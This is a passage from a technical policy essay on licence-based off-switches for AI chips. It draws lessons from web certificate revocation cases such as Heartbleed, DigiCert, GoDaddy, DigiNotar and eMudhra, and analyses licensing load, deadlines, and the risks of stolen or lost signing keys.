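| 14-day licence | At least 12 days | At least 12 days | 14 days' worth |
| 7-day licence, then a week at 20% | At least 5 days | At least 12 days | 8.4 days' worth |

A week at one-fifth speed gives lawful owners seven more days of service, while a developer who was refused permission gains only the equivalent of 1.4 days of full-speed computing. This tradeoff works well against training, but less well against someone who already has a dangerous model and can run it at the reduced speed.

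The slow week would also need protection against restarts. If a chip began a new slow week whenever someone switched it off and on, the holder could restart it every seven days and keep 20% of its performance indefinitely. To prevent this, the chip could record when it had used up its slow week in memory that survives without power. It could instead drop to 1% after any restart without a licence, but that would hurt a hospital that lost power during a licensing outage.

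The hardware for a cut to 20% has so far worked only in simulation. Ma and Forzani describe a complete shutdown as a single point of failure that would also stop harmless programs on the same chip, so they looked for cuts that slow AI and leave other work mostly alone. Such cuts would not help the hospital or the bank, because they need the chips to run AI.

If a chip has been smuggled, the authority would be happy to slow everything it does, so a cut to the chip's clock frequencies, which Ma and Forzani set aside as too broad, might be the better choice. In their simulation, running the chip's internal network at an eighth of its normal frequency reduced performance by 87% when a model was processing a prompt and by 59% when it was generating an answer. The holder would still have about two-fifths of the chip's performance for generating answers, so the authority would have to combine this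 cut with another.

Ma and Forzani also assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip's circuits. If only a few controls set the chip's speed, a well-equipped holder would have far fewer places to attack than with Petrie's thousands of blocks. Designers would therefore have to build the slow mode into the blocks themselves, perhaps by having them let through only one operation in five.

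## Can a large number of devices be cut off on time?

An authority sometimes has to cut off hundreds of thousands of devices by a deadline. Certificate authorities have tried to revoke certificates on that scale several times since 2014, and they have often finished late. Traffic was a serious problem in the early cases, but engineers have largely solved it, and an authority that licensed AI chips could handle its messages with modest equipment. The delays now come mostly from customers who can't replace their certificates in time, and from certificate authorities that don't want to take those customers' websites offline. An authority would probably hesitate even longer to disable chips, because owners can't download replacements as they can with certificates.

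### Traffic after Heartbleed

When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed bug in April 2014, Cloudflare, which delivers websites through its own network, was managing certificates for many of its customers. It replaced them all and revoked the old ones about nine days later. According to Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014), this made the CRL of its main CA, GlobalSign, grow more than 200-fold, from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Netcraft separately measured the list at 4.5 megabytes in *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami*.

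Browsers that checked the list now had to download the longer version, which added about 40 gigabits per second to internet traffic. Cloudflare estimated that this would have cost GlobalSign $400,000 a month, at $10 a month for each megabit per second. Amazon's listed prices would have made it more than $950,000. Cloudflare carried most of the extra traffic itself and did not charge for it. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (2025), a paper on revocation in Firefox, cites the $400,000 estimate as an actual increase in one CA's monthly bill.

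Even at Cloudflare, the sudden growth of the revocation list caused "major disruptions" in the systems that store copies of files on its network, according to the company's *Heartbleed Revisited*. Dumitraș (2014), a security researcher, describes other CAs' lists growing a hundredfold and their servers no longer responding under the traffic. He also found that many website administrators had obtained a new certificate without revoking the old one, or had kept the same key pair. In either case, a thief with the old key could still impersonate the website.

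Cloudflare said it had not acted sooner because of the cost of revocation. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is inefficient in an emergency because a browser has to download the whole list to check one website, and the list is longest just after a disaster.

### OCSP and CRLite

OCSP answers are short, but browsers request many of them. At its peak in early 2025, Let's Encrypt received about 340 billion OCSP requests a month. Aas's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* puts this at more than 140,000 requests a second. Only 15,000 of those reached Let's Encrypt's own servers, and Akamai, a content delivery network that donated its services, answered the rest from stored copies.

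Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly for privacy, because each query revealed to the CA which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. The service could handle the traffic, but running it took considerable resources every year. Let's Encrypt also dropped Must-Staple, which had never gained wide browser support, according to its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*.

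After Let's Encrypt stopped putting the OCSP address in new certificates, it had to wait more than 90 days before closing the service, so that every certificate containing the address could expire. If designers fixed a similar address in an AI chip's circuits, the authority would have to keep it working for as long as the chip lasted.

Firefox's CRLite goes back to sending every browser the full set of revocations, but compresses it heavily. The CAs that Mozilla accepts publish about 3,000 CRLs, which total 300 megabytes. According to Mozilla, a Firefox user downloads an average of 300 kilobytes a day. This includes a complete 4-megabyte file every 45 days and small updates in between.

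The original version of CRLite used a series of Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a certificate, a program computes several hashes of it. Each hash points to a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To look up a certificate, the program computes the same hashes and checks those positions. If any of them holds a 0, the certificate is definitely not in the filter. If they all hold a 1, the certificate is probably in the filter, but other certificates may have set those bits.

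A browser can't block websites because of coincidences, so CRLite records the errors too. Suppose there are 1,000 revoked certificates and 100,000 good ones, and each filter wrongly matches 1% of the certificates that are not in it:

1. The first filter contains the 1,000 revoked certificates. It also wrongly matches about 1,000 good ones.
2. The second filter contains those 1,000 good certificates. It wrongly matches about 10 revoked ones.
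3. The third filter contains those 10 revoked certificates. It wrongly matches about 10 of the good ones in the second filter.
4. The fourth filter contains those 10 good certificates and probably matches none of the revoked ones in the third, so the series can end there.

The browser checks a certificate against the filters in order and stops at the first one it doesn't match. The certificate is good if that is the first or third filter, and revoked if it is the second or fourth. A certificate that matches all four is also good. These answers contain no errors, because Mozilla has already tested every certificate.

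Mozilla therefore needs to know about every certificate in advance. Insufficient Coffee (2020), a blog explaining CRLite, lists three inputs: the CAs that CRLite covers, all their valid certificates (which Mozilla can get from public logs), and all the unexpired certificates those CAs have revoked. The 2017 design would have needed a first download of 10 megabytes, then 580 kilobytes a day. The filters grew along with the web, and Firefox has since adopted a more compact successor.

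AI chips are a much easier case, because the chipmaker knows every serial number and there are far fewer chips than certificates. If the chipmaker numbered its chips consecutively, it could publish a list with one bit per chip, 1 for revoked and 0 for good. A list for a million chips would take up 125 kilobytes without compression.

Such a list would help customers who check rented GPUs. The bank could download it every day and check a GPU without querying Nvidia, so attestation would no longer fail when Nvidia's OCSP service did. The list would not help a stop command, since a smuggler would block it. Nvidia might dislike that the list would let anyone count how many chips it had revoked.

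### How many licences must the authority sign?

Licensing takes more computation than publishing a list. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, every security block on a chip needs its own licence. If there are a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day, the authority has to sign

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 billion licences a day,

or about 23,000 a second. Petrie uses the same inputs to estimate the total over five years, but they give 3.65 trillion licences instead of the 36 trillion in his paper. The error is harmless, because with fewer licences a repeated nonce is even less likely than he calculated.

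The authority can't reuse answers the way Akamai did for Let's Encrypt, because each licence is valid for only one nonce. But a chip can collect the nonces from all its blocks and send them together, so the authority receives only 23 bundles a second. Each bundle contains 16 kilobytes of nonces, and each reply contains about 64 kilobytes of signatures, assuming 64 bytes per signature. The total is about 15 megabits per second for both directions combined, which an ordinary office connection could carry.

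An ordinary processor core can compute tens of thousands of such signatures a second. The authority would want to keep its signing key in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key. These may be slower. The table assumes 10,000 signatures a second per module.

| AI chips | Signatures per second | Modules needed | Bundles per second | Data in both directions |
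|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 23,000 | 3 | 23 | 15 megabits per second |
| 10 million | 231,000 | 24 | 231 | 148 megabits per second |
| 100 million | 2.3 million | 232 | 2,315 | 1.5 gigabits per second |

Chipmakers have sold millions of AI chips, but even 100 million would send fewer bundles per second than the 15,000 requests that reached the servers of Let's Encrypt, a charity. They would need less than a twentieth of the bandwidth that GlobalSign's revocation list used after Heartbleed. With 10,000 blocks per chip, every figure except the number of bundles would be ten times higher, and the authority would need spare capacity for the surge after an outage. This would still cost little compared with the chips.

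Licences have another advantage in an emergency. Cutting off many chips reduces a licensing authority's workload because it signs fewer licences, whereas a CA that revokes many certificates has to publish a longer list or answer more queries.

An authority could still fail through poor preparation. In November 2021, the private keys of more than 400,000 GoDaddy certificates were exposed. According to iTnews' *GoDaddy took weeks to revoke compromised certificates*, GoDaddy's systems could not handle that many revocations. Even if nothing had gone wrong, they would have needed over 50 hours, at about two revocations a second. Revoking a certificate takes very little computation, so GoDaddy could have fixed this with better software and more servers, and it promised to add servers.

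### Deadlines that CAs missed

The CA/Browser Forum sets the deadlines for revocation. A CA has 24 hours if a private key has leaked, or if the CA can no longer rely on its check that a customer controls a web address. For most other faults it has five days, though it should try to finish within 24 hours. A certificate that breaks the CA's own published policies falls under the five-day rule, which GoDaddy quotes on Mozilla Bugzilla. The same rule exempts short-lived certificates, which the CA can leave to expire.

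| Case | Fault | Certificates affected | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt, 2020 | Software skipped a check | 3,048,289 | 5 days | Revoked 1,706,950 on time and left most of the rest |
| GoDaddy, 2021 | Exposed private keys | Over 400,000 | 24 hours | About 310,000 still unrevoked after 5 days |
| DigiCert, 2024 | Missing underscore in a check | 83,267 | 24 hours | Revoked all after 5 days |
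| GoDaddy, 2026 | Mismatch with published policies | 404,607 | 5 days | Revoked 170,566 on time and finished within about 4 more days |

GoDaddy's revocation in October 2026, which followed errors in its policy documents, suggests that computing capacity is no longer the main problem. The company began contacting customers on 14 October and had until 23:45 UTC on 18 October to revoke the affected certificates. By the deadline it had revoked 42% of them. Less than six hours later it had revoked almost 57,000 more, bringing the total to 227,422. At that pace it could have revoked all of them in about 41 hours. It spent much of the five days emailing, texting and phoning customers to get them to install replacements before their old certificates were revoked.

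By 22 October, GoDaddy had slightly reduced its count of affected certificates, and none of them was still valid, according to Antipov. Gibraltar's government was still installing replacements that day. It asked website visitors not to click past security warnings or enter payment details, GBC reported. British officials had warned the day before about a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and Gibraltar's government also had to explain that the security warnings were unrelated to it.

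Other CAs had carried out mass revocations for similar reasons earlier in the year. SSL.com revoked certificates in April because its checks of web addresses had not quite followed the required method, though the results were correct, according to its *Compliance Update* (2026). In July the Greek CA HARICA had to revoke almost four months' worth of certificates it had issued through a service for universities. Some administrators who had already replaced theirs after an earlier incident had to do it again, according to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026). Administrators who have been through this a few times may reasonably doubt that the next revocation is urgent.

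### The restraining order against DigiCert

DigiCert's 2024 case shows in more detail how a deadline can slip. A customer can prove that it controls a web address by adding a random value, which the CA has chosen, to the address's public records. In some cases the value has to start with an underscore, so that it can't coincide with an address that an ordinary user of the website controls. DigiCert had been leaving the underscore out. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, a thread on Mozilla's bug tracker, gives the timeline in UTC:

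- **29 July, 02:17:** DigiCert reported the fault publicly.
- **29 July, 22:36:** It had identified the affected certificates and gave customers 24 hours' notice.
- **30 July, 11:33:** It learned that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, had applied for a temporary restraining order.
- **30 July, 19:01:** A federal court granted the order.
- **30 July, 19:52:** DigiCert postponed the deadline for all its affected customers to 3 August.

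In his first report Rowley had written that DigiCert did not expect any delay. But the company took 20 hours to send the notices, partly because the only team with access to the data was not readily available. Some customers mistook the email for phishing, and others missed the warning DigiCert had posted in their accounts because they did not log in.

The court order concerned one customer's certificates. DigiCert could have revoked the others on time, but it had also heard from customers who ran critical infrastructure and decided that some of them needed longer. It tried to decide which cases were exceptional, but customers sent so many requests that on 1 August it gave up and let everyone wait until 3 August, unless they had confirmed that they had finished. The most common reason customers gave was that they did not have enough time.

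Google's Chrome team, which decides whether Chrome accepts a CA's certificates, did not approve the delay in advance. It told DigiCert that it expected CAs to follow the rules and had no authority to grant exceptions, but that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. It also said the delay alone would not lead to sanctions. Afterwards it agreed that customers had faced real difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure.

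Several people in the thread thought DigiCert had been too lenient. One argued that it should have revoked all the certificates before telling anyone, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. Another proposed contracts that would treat such lawsuits as a breach. Tim Hollebeek of DigiCert replied that he didn't think a company could restrict people's right to go to court. He also declined to promise that DigiCert would never delay a revocation again.

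### Why authorities wait

Suppose that waiting five more days carries a probability *p* that somebody exploits the fault, and that this would do harm *H*. Revoking today would do harm *C* to customers who haven't installed a replacement. Waiting is the better choice if

*p* × *H* < *C*.

In DigiCert's case, waiting to revoke the certificates may well have been right. *C* was large and nearly certain, since tens of thousands of certificates would have stopped working, some in critical infrastructure. *H* could have been large too, but *p* was probably very small, because an attacker would have needed to notice the missing underscore and find a website where it mattered.

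CAs also have a reason to wait that applies even when *p* × *H* is larger than *C*. If a CA cuts off a hospital's website, the hospital will know within minutes whom to complain to or sue. If the CA instead delays a revocation and a thief uses the certificate, the victim may never learn that the delay made the theft possible. The CA therefore gets most of the blame for *C* but little for *H*. This could make it wait too long, and the Chrome team complained in the DigiCert thread that delays were becoming routine.

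Let's Encrypt weighed these harms more openly in 2020. A website's owner can publish a CAA record, which names the CAs that may issue certificates for the site. Let's Encrypt had to recheck these records shortly before issuing some certificates. When one of these certificates covered several addresses, a bug made the software check one address several times and skip the others. Let's Encrypt (2020) told its users that the bug affected 3,048,289 certificates.

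Let's Encrypt revoked 1,706,505 certificates that it was confident their owners had already replaced, according to its *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020). It also revoked 445 certificates for websites whose records forbade it to issue them, without waiting for replacements, because those websites' owners were the most likely to have a real complaint. It would revoke the remaining certificates, up to 1.3 million, only when it was confident that doing so would not be "needlessly disruptive".

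Let's Encrypt judged in its report on Mozilla's bug tracker that the bug was unlikely to have put many certificates in the wrong hands. The remaining certificates would also expire soon without any action, since they lasted only 90 days, as SecurityWeek noted. Leaving a million certificates in use would have been much harder to defend if they had lasted several years.

GoDaddy's 2021 case is the least excusable of the four. The private keys had been exposed, so *p* was much higher than in a case of faulty paperwork. Yet GoDaddy admitted on Mozilla Bugzilla that about 310,000 certificates were still unrevoked five days after it had identified them.

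### The same decision about a data centre

An authority for AI chips would find *C* harder to accept. A well-prepared website owner can replace a certificate in minutes at almost no cost, but the owner of 10,000 refused chips would have to spend $300 million on replacements, at $30,000 each, and might wait months for delivery. Until then, customers who had done nothing wrong would also lose access to computing.

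How much the authority hesitates would depend on whom it was cutting off. Smuggled chips would be the easiest case, because their holder would have to admit to having them before he could sue. A flaw in a whole chip model would be closest to DigiCert's case, with thousands of lawful owners asking for more time. If the authority wanted to stop one developer's training run, it would face only one owner, but that owner could afford excellent lawyers and might also run services for hospitals and banks on the same chips. *H* might be enormous in this case, but experts would probably disagree about *p*, and the developer would certainly dispute it.

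With expiring licences, blocking a shutdown message would not keep a chip running, but officials could still hesitate to cut it off. With millions of chips, software would have to approve nearly all renewals automatically, so a chip would stop only if an official decided to refuse its renewal. A worried official could put off that decision by letting the software renew the licence for another week, much as DigiCert put off its deadline.

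The authority could reverse this by making renewal depend on a regular event, such as an inspector's report every three months. If no report arrived, the software would refuse to renew the licences without anyone ordering it. Enforcement would be firmer, but an inspector's illness or a lost file could shut down a data centre.

A long licence would also give courts time to intervene. Alegeus got its court order about 20 hours after DigiCert's notice. With a seven-day licence that renews every two days, a refused owner would have between five and seven days before the chips stopped, so a judge could easily hear the case first and order the authority to keep signing. With a 12-hour licence, the chips would probably stop before a judge had read the application. The long licence protects an owner from a mistaken or unlawful refusal, but it could also let a developer with a plausible argument keep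 a dangerous run going for weeks while the case went on.

In such a case, a warned developer could copy the half-trained model to other machines, which is a reason to follow the advice to revoke first and tell customers afterwards. But if the refusal was a mistake, the owner would need the warning to appeal. An authority could refuse without notice only when it suspected dangerous training, and give notice in all other cases. It would have to make that rule, and decide which services could ask for more time, before any emergency. DigiCert tried to sort its customers after the deadline had become urgent, and was unable to do so.

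### Rehearsals and automatic replacement

Mozilla now requires CAs to prepare for mass revocations. Let's Encrypt (2026) described its annual rehearsal, in which staff pretended to have missed a rule change about how long a CA can reuse its checks of web addresses. They stopped issuing certificates on a test system, fixed the imaginary fault, worked out which certificates it affected, and prepared to revoke them there. They did not revoke any certificates that real websites were using.

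This is good practice for the CA's staff and software. It would have exposed that only one team at DigiCert could find the affected certificates. But it can't show how hundreds of thousands of customers will respond. GoDaddy activated its mass revocation plan immediately in October 2026, but 58% of the certificates were still unrevoked at the deadline.

Automatic replacement has probably helped more. Let's Encrypt was built around programs that renew certificates automatically, and in 2020 its users replaced more than 1.7 million certificates within days. Most affected DigiCert customers did not use automation, which DigiCert considered the main cause of the delay.

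However, a program that only follows a 60-day renewal schedule won't renew early when the CA plans to revoke its certificate tomorrow. Engineers have added a signal called ARI (ACME Renewal Information), which a CA can use to request immediate renewal. Let's Encrypt included ARI in the 2026 rehearsal. It works only if both the CA and the website's program support it, and in 2024 the Chrome team thought too few CAs and programs did for ARI to make much difference in a large revocation.

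Even a highly automated organisation can miss the deadline. Microsoft runs its own CA, and about 90% of the web addresses it covers were understood to get their certificates automatically, yet it failed to complete a revocation within five days. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*, the company explained that it could replace certificates quickly, but that many of its customers' services would not start using the new ones until someone next deployed an update.

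For AI chips, automation would help when the authority cancels something that software can replace, such as a firmware version or a signing certificate. A data centre could install the new version on a few machines at a time and keep the rest running. If the authority cancels the chips themselves, a cloud company could only move its customers' work to other chips automatically. That would be practical for a few hundred chips, but not if the authority cancelled every chip of the same model.

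A chip authority could also run a more realistic rehearsal than a CA can. It could refuse licences to 1% of a country's chips for an hour and check that they stopped, that the customers' work moved elsewhere, and that the chips started again. In a country with a million chips, each rented at $3 an hour, the lost computing would cost about $30,000. Owners could nominate a group of machines and a quiet hour. The authority should not choose the chips at random, because a random 1% would almost certainly include some chips from any training run that uses tens of thousands together, and losing even one can interrupt the whole run.

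This would test the equipment and the cooperation of lawful owners, but not whether officials were willing to refuse licences to a powerful company that had not volunteered.

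## What can an intruder or a broken key do to the whole system?

GoDaddy, DigiCert and Let's Encrypt made mistakes, but their signing keys were safe. An intruder who can use a CA's signing key can impersonate almost any website, because browsers generally accept any CA on their list for any address. The web has survived several failures of this kind because browser makers could remove the CA and its customers could switch to a competitor. If an AI chip had one authority's root key fixed in its circuits, neither remedy would be available.

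The damage would depend on how the authority disables chips. If it sends stop commands, a thief with the key that signs them could shut down lawful chips. If chips instead stop working unless their licences are renewed, a thief with the licence key could keep smuggled chips running. It would probably be worse for the authority to lose the licence key than for a thief to copy it, because every lawful chip would stop within days as its licence expired.

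### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch CA that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011, and on 10 July he began issuing himself certificates in other organisations' names. The security company Fox-IT later counted at least 531 of them, for addresses belonging to Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Skype and the CIA, among others.

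DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it did not tell browser makers or the public. It also missed a certificate that covered Google's services, including Gmail. In August somebody used that certificate to intercept connections in Iran. Late that month, an Iranian user asked on Google's help forum why Chrome was warning him about Gmail. The warning appeared because Google had built into Chrome a list of the keys allowed to sign certificates for its own websites, and DigiNotar's was not on it. DigiNotar's parent company admitted the break-in on 30 August, six weeks after DigiNotar discovered it.

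Fox-IT estimated the number of victims from DigiNotar's OCSP records, which logged browsers' requests to check whether a certificate had been revoked. Browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had checked the false Google certificate. Nobody had blocked these checks, but DigiNotar's server returned "good" because it did so for every serial number that was not on its revocation list. The intruder had tampered with the company's logs, so DigiNotar could not list every certificate he had signed. In September it changed the server to return "good" only for certificates in its own records.

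DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware security modules, which should have stopped the intruder from copying them. But a module signs whatever an authorised computer sends it, and the intruder controlled those computers. One administrator password gave access to all the CA servers. DigiNotar had also apparently left some keys active so it could publish its revocation lists automatically.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities within days of the disclosure. The Dutch government took over the company's operations on 3 September and asked Microsoft to delay the removal in the Netherlands by a week, because government websites still depended on DigiNotar's certificates. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

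### eMudhra's eight keys

The Indian CA eMudhra made its own keys insecure, with no intruder involved. In April 2025 it created eight intermediate certificates without following proper procedures for generating the keys (Geller, 2026, *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites*). Outsiders could therefore work out the private keys. Six of the intermediates were for websites and two were for signing software (EconoTimes, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Block eMudhra Certificates After Key Flaw*).

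Nobody reported the fault for 18 months. On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne proved to browser makers that he had all eight keys by using each one to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) puts his report at 18:05 UTC. Google blocked the keys instead of individual certificates, so Chrome would also reject any other certificate for the same keys. Users did not have to update or restart the browser. Mozilla received its report at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*.

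Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to the disclosure website *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). eMudhra also revoked the certificates, but many programs never check for revocation and needed an update. The website lists about two dozen pieces of software used by developers, including versions of Linux and programming languages. Most had an update soon after the disclosure, but updates for a few were still in progress.

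The major browsers were probably never at risk, because they accept only certificates that appear in public logs, and the logs contained no entries for these intermediates from the period. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the keys against software without that rule.

Mozilla told other software makers that they needed to do nothing if their software reliably checked for revocation and refused to connect when it couldn't complete the check. If it could block individual intermediate certificates, they should block the affected ones. Otherwise they should consider removing the root certificate above them, which would also cut off websites whose own keys were sound. Mozilla removed one eMudhra root from the list it shares with other software and warned that some servers would become unavailable to those programs' users. Mozilla's incident record, *eMudhra*, links to reports that two Indian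 government websites no longer loaded.

eMudhra initially estimated that about 30,000 certificates would have to be replaced, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). It then announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. It had not convinced Google that its other keys were safe, so Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) set a cut-off for its remaining root. Chrome would reject certificates first logged after 16 November but continue to accept older ones, which gave existing customers time to move.

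### Certificates from hijacked domains

An attacker can also get false certificates from a CA whose keys and staff have not been compromised. In September 2026, attackers took over the registries that run the internet domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). A registry's records determine which servers answer for each address under its domain. By changing those records, the attackers could pass the test CAs usually use to check that an applicant controls an address.

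iTnews counted 32 false certificates by comparing public logs with Chrome's blocklist, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. The attackers obtained them between 22 and 27 September, most within about 90 minutes of the start of each hijack. Twelve were for Google and YouTube addresses, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says the company has no reason to believe that the certificate authorities did anything wrong.

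Google blocked the certificates in Chrome and had the CAs revoke them. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Google's warning that it might have missed some and that its blocks do not reliably protect people who use other software. A risk also remained after the owners recovered their domains, because a CA can reuse an earlier check of a domain, currently for up to 200 days. An attacker who has passed the check once may therefore be able to get more certificates later. Google advised owners to publish a restrictive CAA record to prevent this.

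An attacker could deceive a chip authority in the same way by changing its records of who owns which chip. If the attacker marked a cloud company's 10,000 chips as stolen, the authority would refuse to license them, even though its keys and software were working as intended. A smuggler could do the reverse by taking over the account of a company that had closed and continuing to renew licences in its name.

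### What saved the web

No higher key can cancel a CA's root key, but a browser maker can delete it from its browser's list of trusted roots. Browser makers could therefore remove DigiNotar even though DigiNotar no longer knew what it had signed. Its customers could cope with the removal because they could get certificates from another CA, and the removal was quick because browsers update themselves. The slow repairs after eMudhra's failure were mostly in software that does not update itself or has no list of blocked intermediates.

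It also helped that both companies were small. In 2020 Let's Encrypt left about a million faulty certificates in use to avoid disrupting websites. If an intruder had stolen its root key, browser makers would have had to choose between accepting forged certificates and breaking a large part of the web. They would probably have looked for a compromise, such as accepting only certificates logged before the theft. A chip authority would be in a more extreme position than Let's Encrypt, because every chip with the off-switch would depend on it.

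In Petrie's embedded off-switch, each security block has the authority's public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets when it makes the chip. Petrie chose this because if the factory programmed the key afterwards, somebody could enter the wrong one, by mistake or deliberately. Mask ROM also prevents a smuggler from substituting his own key.

But nobody else can replace the key either. Microsoft could send PCs new Secure Boot certificates before the old ones expired, whereas these chips would accept the same key until their owners scrapped them. No competing authority could license them, and no software update could change the part of the circuit that holds the key.

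A mistake like eMudhra's would therefore be very expensive. Suppose an authority generated its key badly, chipmakers built the public key into all new chips, and somebody discovered the fault 18 months later. If total computing power doubles every ten months, as in an estimate Petrie cites, chips with the bad key would by then provide about 71% of the total. Replacing just a million of them at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion.

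### Would a spare key help?

Designers could build in more than one key. Some of NXP's i.MX processors, which are used in cars and industrial equipment, can store a fingerprint of four root keys, and the manufacturer can retire up to three of those keys by blowing fuses. An AI chip could hold a spare public key, with the matching private key locked away in another country. An order signed with the spare key would make the chip stop accepting the main one.

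An order to retire a key would work well if the authority lost its main key, because every lawful owner would want to switch. It would also help against a stolen stop-command key if owners installed the order before the thief used the key. But it would do little about a stolen licence key. A smuggler would want his chips to keep accepting the thief's licences, so he would block the order just as he would block a stop command.

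An expiry date on the signing key would avoid this, as it does for website certificates, but the chip has no reliable clock, so it could count licences instead. In the version of Petrie's block with a permanent ID and a licence counter, an offline root key could certify a working key only for, say, licences 53 to 78. If each licence lasted a week, a thief who stole the working key could unlock a chip for at most 26 weeks. The block would need extra circuits to check two signatures, and the authority would have to use its root key about twice a year. If it forgot, lawful chips would stop working, much as O2's data service did when Ericsson's certificate expired.

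### Stolen keys and lost keys

A thief who has copied a key can usually sign the same messages as the authority. Which messages those are depends on how the authority disables chips:

| Way of disabling | Thief copies the key | Authority loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | He can shut down every chip that his order reaches | It can't stop any chips, but all of them keep working |
| Expiring licence | He can keep any chip running, but can't stop one | Every chip stops when its allowance runs out |
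| Refusing to vouch | He can certify false chips or, with the key for status answers, report good chips as revoked | It can't certify new chips or sign status answers, so checks that hard-fail reject good chips |

Someone who used a stolen stop-command key would mostly harm lawful owners who had left their chips connected, because careful smugglers would have isolated theirs long before. If the command disabled chips permanently, the thief could destroy $30 billion worth of hardware with one signature. A hostile government might want to do this just before a war. Owners would have no time to disconnect their chips unless somebody discovered the theft first.

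A thief who stole a licence key would be more likely to use it to make money. He could sell licences to smugglers, who would send him their chips' nonces and receive valid licences back. The authority might not notice for months, because chips licensed by the thief would look like chips that nobody was using. Once it discovered the theft, it wouldn't help to stop signing licences, because that would shut down the lawful chips and leave the smuggled ones running. The authority would probably keep issuing licences to honest owners, even though everyone else could buy them from the thief.

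A lost licence key would do damage faster. If licences lasted seven days, every lawful chip would stop within a week, and none could run again unless the authority had another copy of the key.

An attacker who seized the only modules holding the key could cause both kinds of damage. With the authority locked out, he could license chips for owners who paid him and let the other licenses expire. A million chips rented at $3 an hour each earn $72 million a day, so he could demand a large ransom. He might not need to remove the modules from the building if he could change the passwords and other credentials that control them.

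A last-resort release key could prevent permanent loss. A court or another trusted body would keep it offline, and it could only be used to switch off the licence check permanently. It would also give owners some protection if the authority went bankrupt, as DigiNotar did. But anyone who stole the key could unlock every chip, so a government that cares mainly about enforcement would probably refuse to create one.

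### Backups, hardware modules and batches

Petrie lists countermeasures against both the loss and the theft of licence keys. He proposes guarding against loss with encrypted backups in different parts of the world, hardware security modules and strict control over who can enter key storage sites. These measures are sensible, but every backup is another copy a thief could steal.

Suppose that in a given year each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 0.1% chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent. With *n* copies, the authority loses them all with probability

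0.01ⁿ,

and a thief gets at least one with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about *n* × 0.1%.

Going from one copy to three cuts the chance of total loss from 1% to one in a million, but raises the chance of theft from 0.1% to 0.3%. Two more copies would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of theft and bring almost no further benefit.

In practice the events would not be independent. The same staff or software might control all the copies, and one ransomware attack could lock every backup connected to the authority's network. Encryption makes a stolen backup useless to the thief, but the authority then has to keep the decryption key just as carefully.

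DigiNotar's intruder didn't need to copy any keys, so hardware security modules, which prevent copying, were not enough to stop him. A similar intruder at a chip authority could do as much harm as the design allowed until staff removed him. If the design used a stop command, one signed order might be enough to disable every chip. In Petrie's firmware design, where the licence itself states how many clock cycles it allows, he could sign one five-year licence for each smuggled chip. Designers should therefore build a cap on the allowance into the chip.

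The embedded off-switch limits the damage better if its nonces are random. The intruder could sign only for nonces that the blocks had already generated, so his customers would get little more than one extra licence per block. But the version with an ID and a counter has predictable nonces, so he could sign all its future licences in advance. Five years of weekly licences for 1,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take 2.6 billion signatures, or about three days on one module that signs 10,000 a second. The counter version makes it easier to refuse a particular chip, but designers who chose it would give up some protection against intruders. A daily limit on the number of signatures, enforced inside the module, would reduce the risk.

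Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a country's million chips came in 20 equal batches, a thief with one key could affect only 50,000 of them. This limits the damage only if the keys don't share a weakness. DigiNotar had several CA servers, but one password gave access to all of them. eMudhra had eight keys and generated all of them badly. An authority would need different staff and equipment for each batch key, and it would have to avoid losing 20 keys instead of one.

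Batches may also fail to protect an individual developer. A developer who buys 50,000 chips at once could receive them all from one batch, and one stolen stop-command key could then shut down the whole cluster. Mixing batches within each data centre would not solve this, because a training run usually can't continue if 5% of its chips suddenly stop. Batches are more useful against stolen licence keys, although smugglers would then look for chips from the affected batch.

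He also proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key. This is a larger change because it affects who can disable the hardware as well as how safely the key is stored.

### When the mathematics is weak

All these countermeasures assume that a forger has to steal or misuse the private key. Someone who found a serious weakness in the signature algorithm itself might be able to produce valid signatures without access to the authority, and modules, backups and batch keys would not stop them.

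This became a more pressing concern on 2 December 2026, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer algorithms (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

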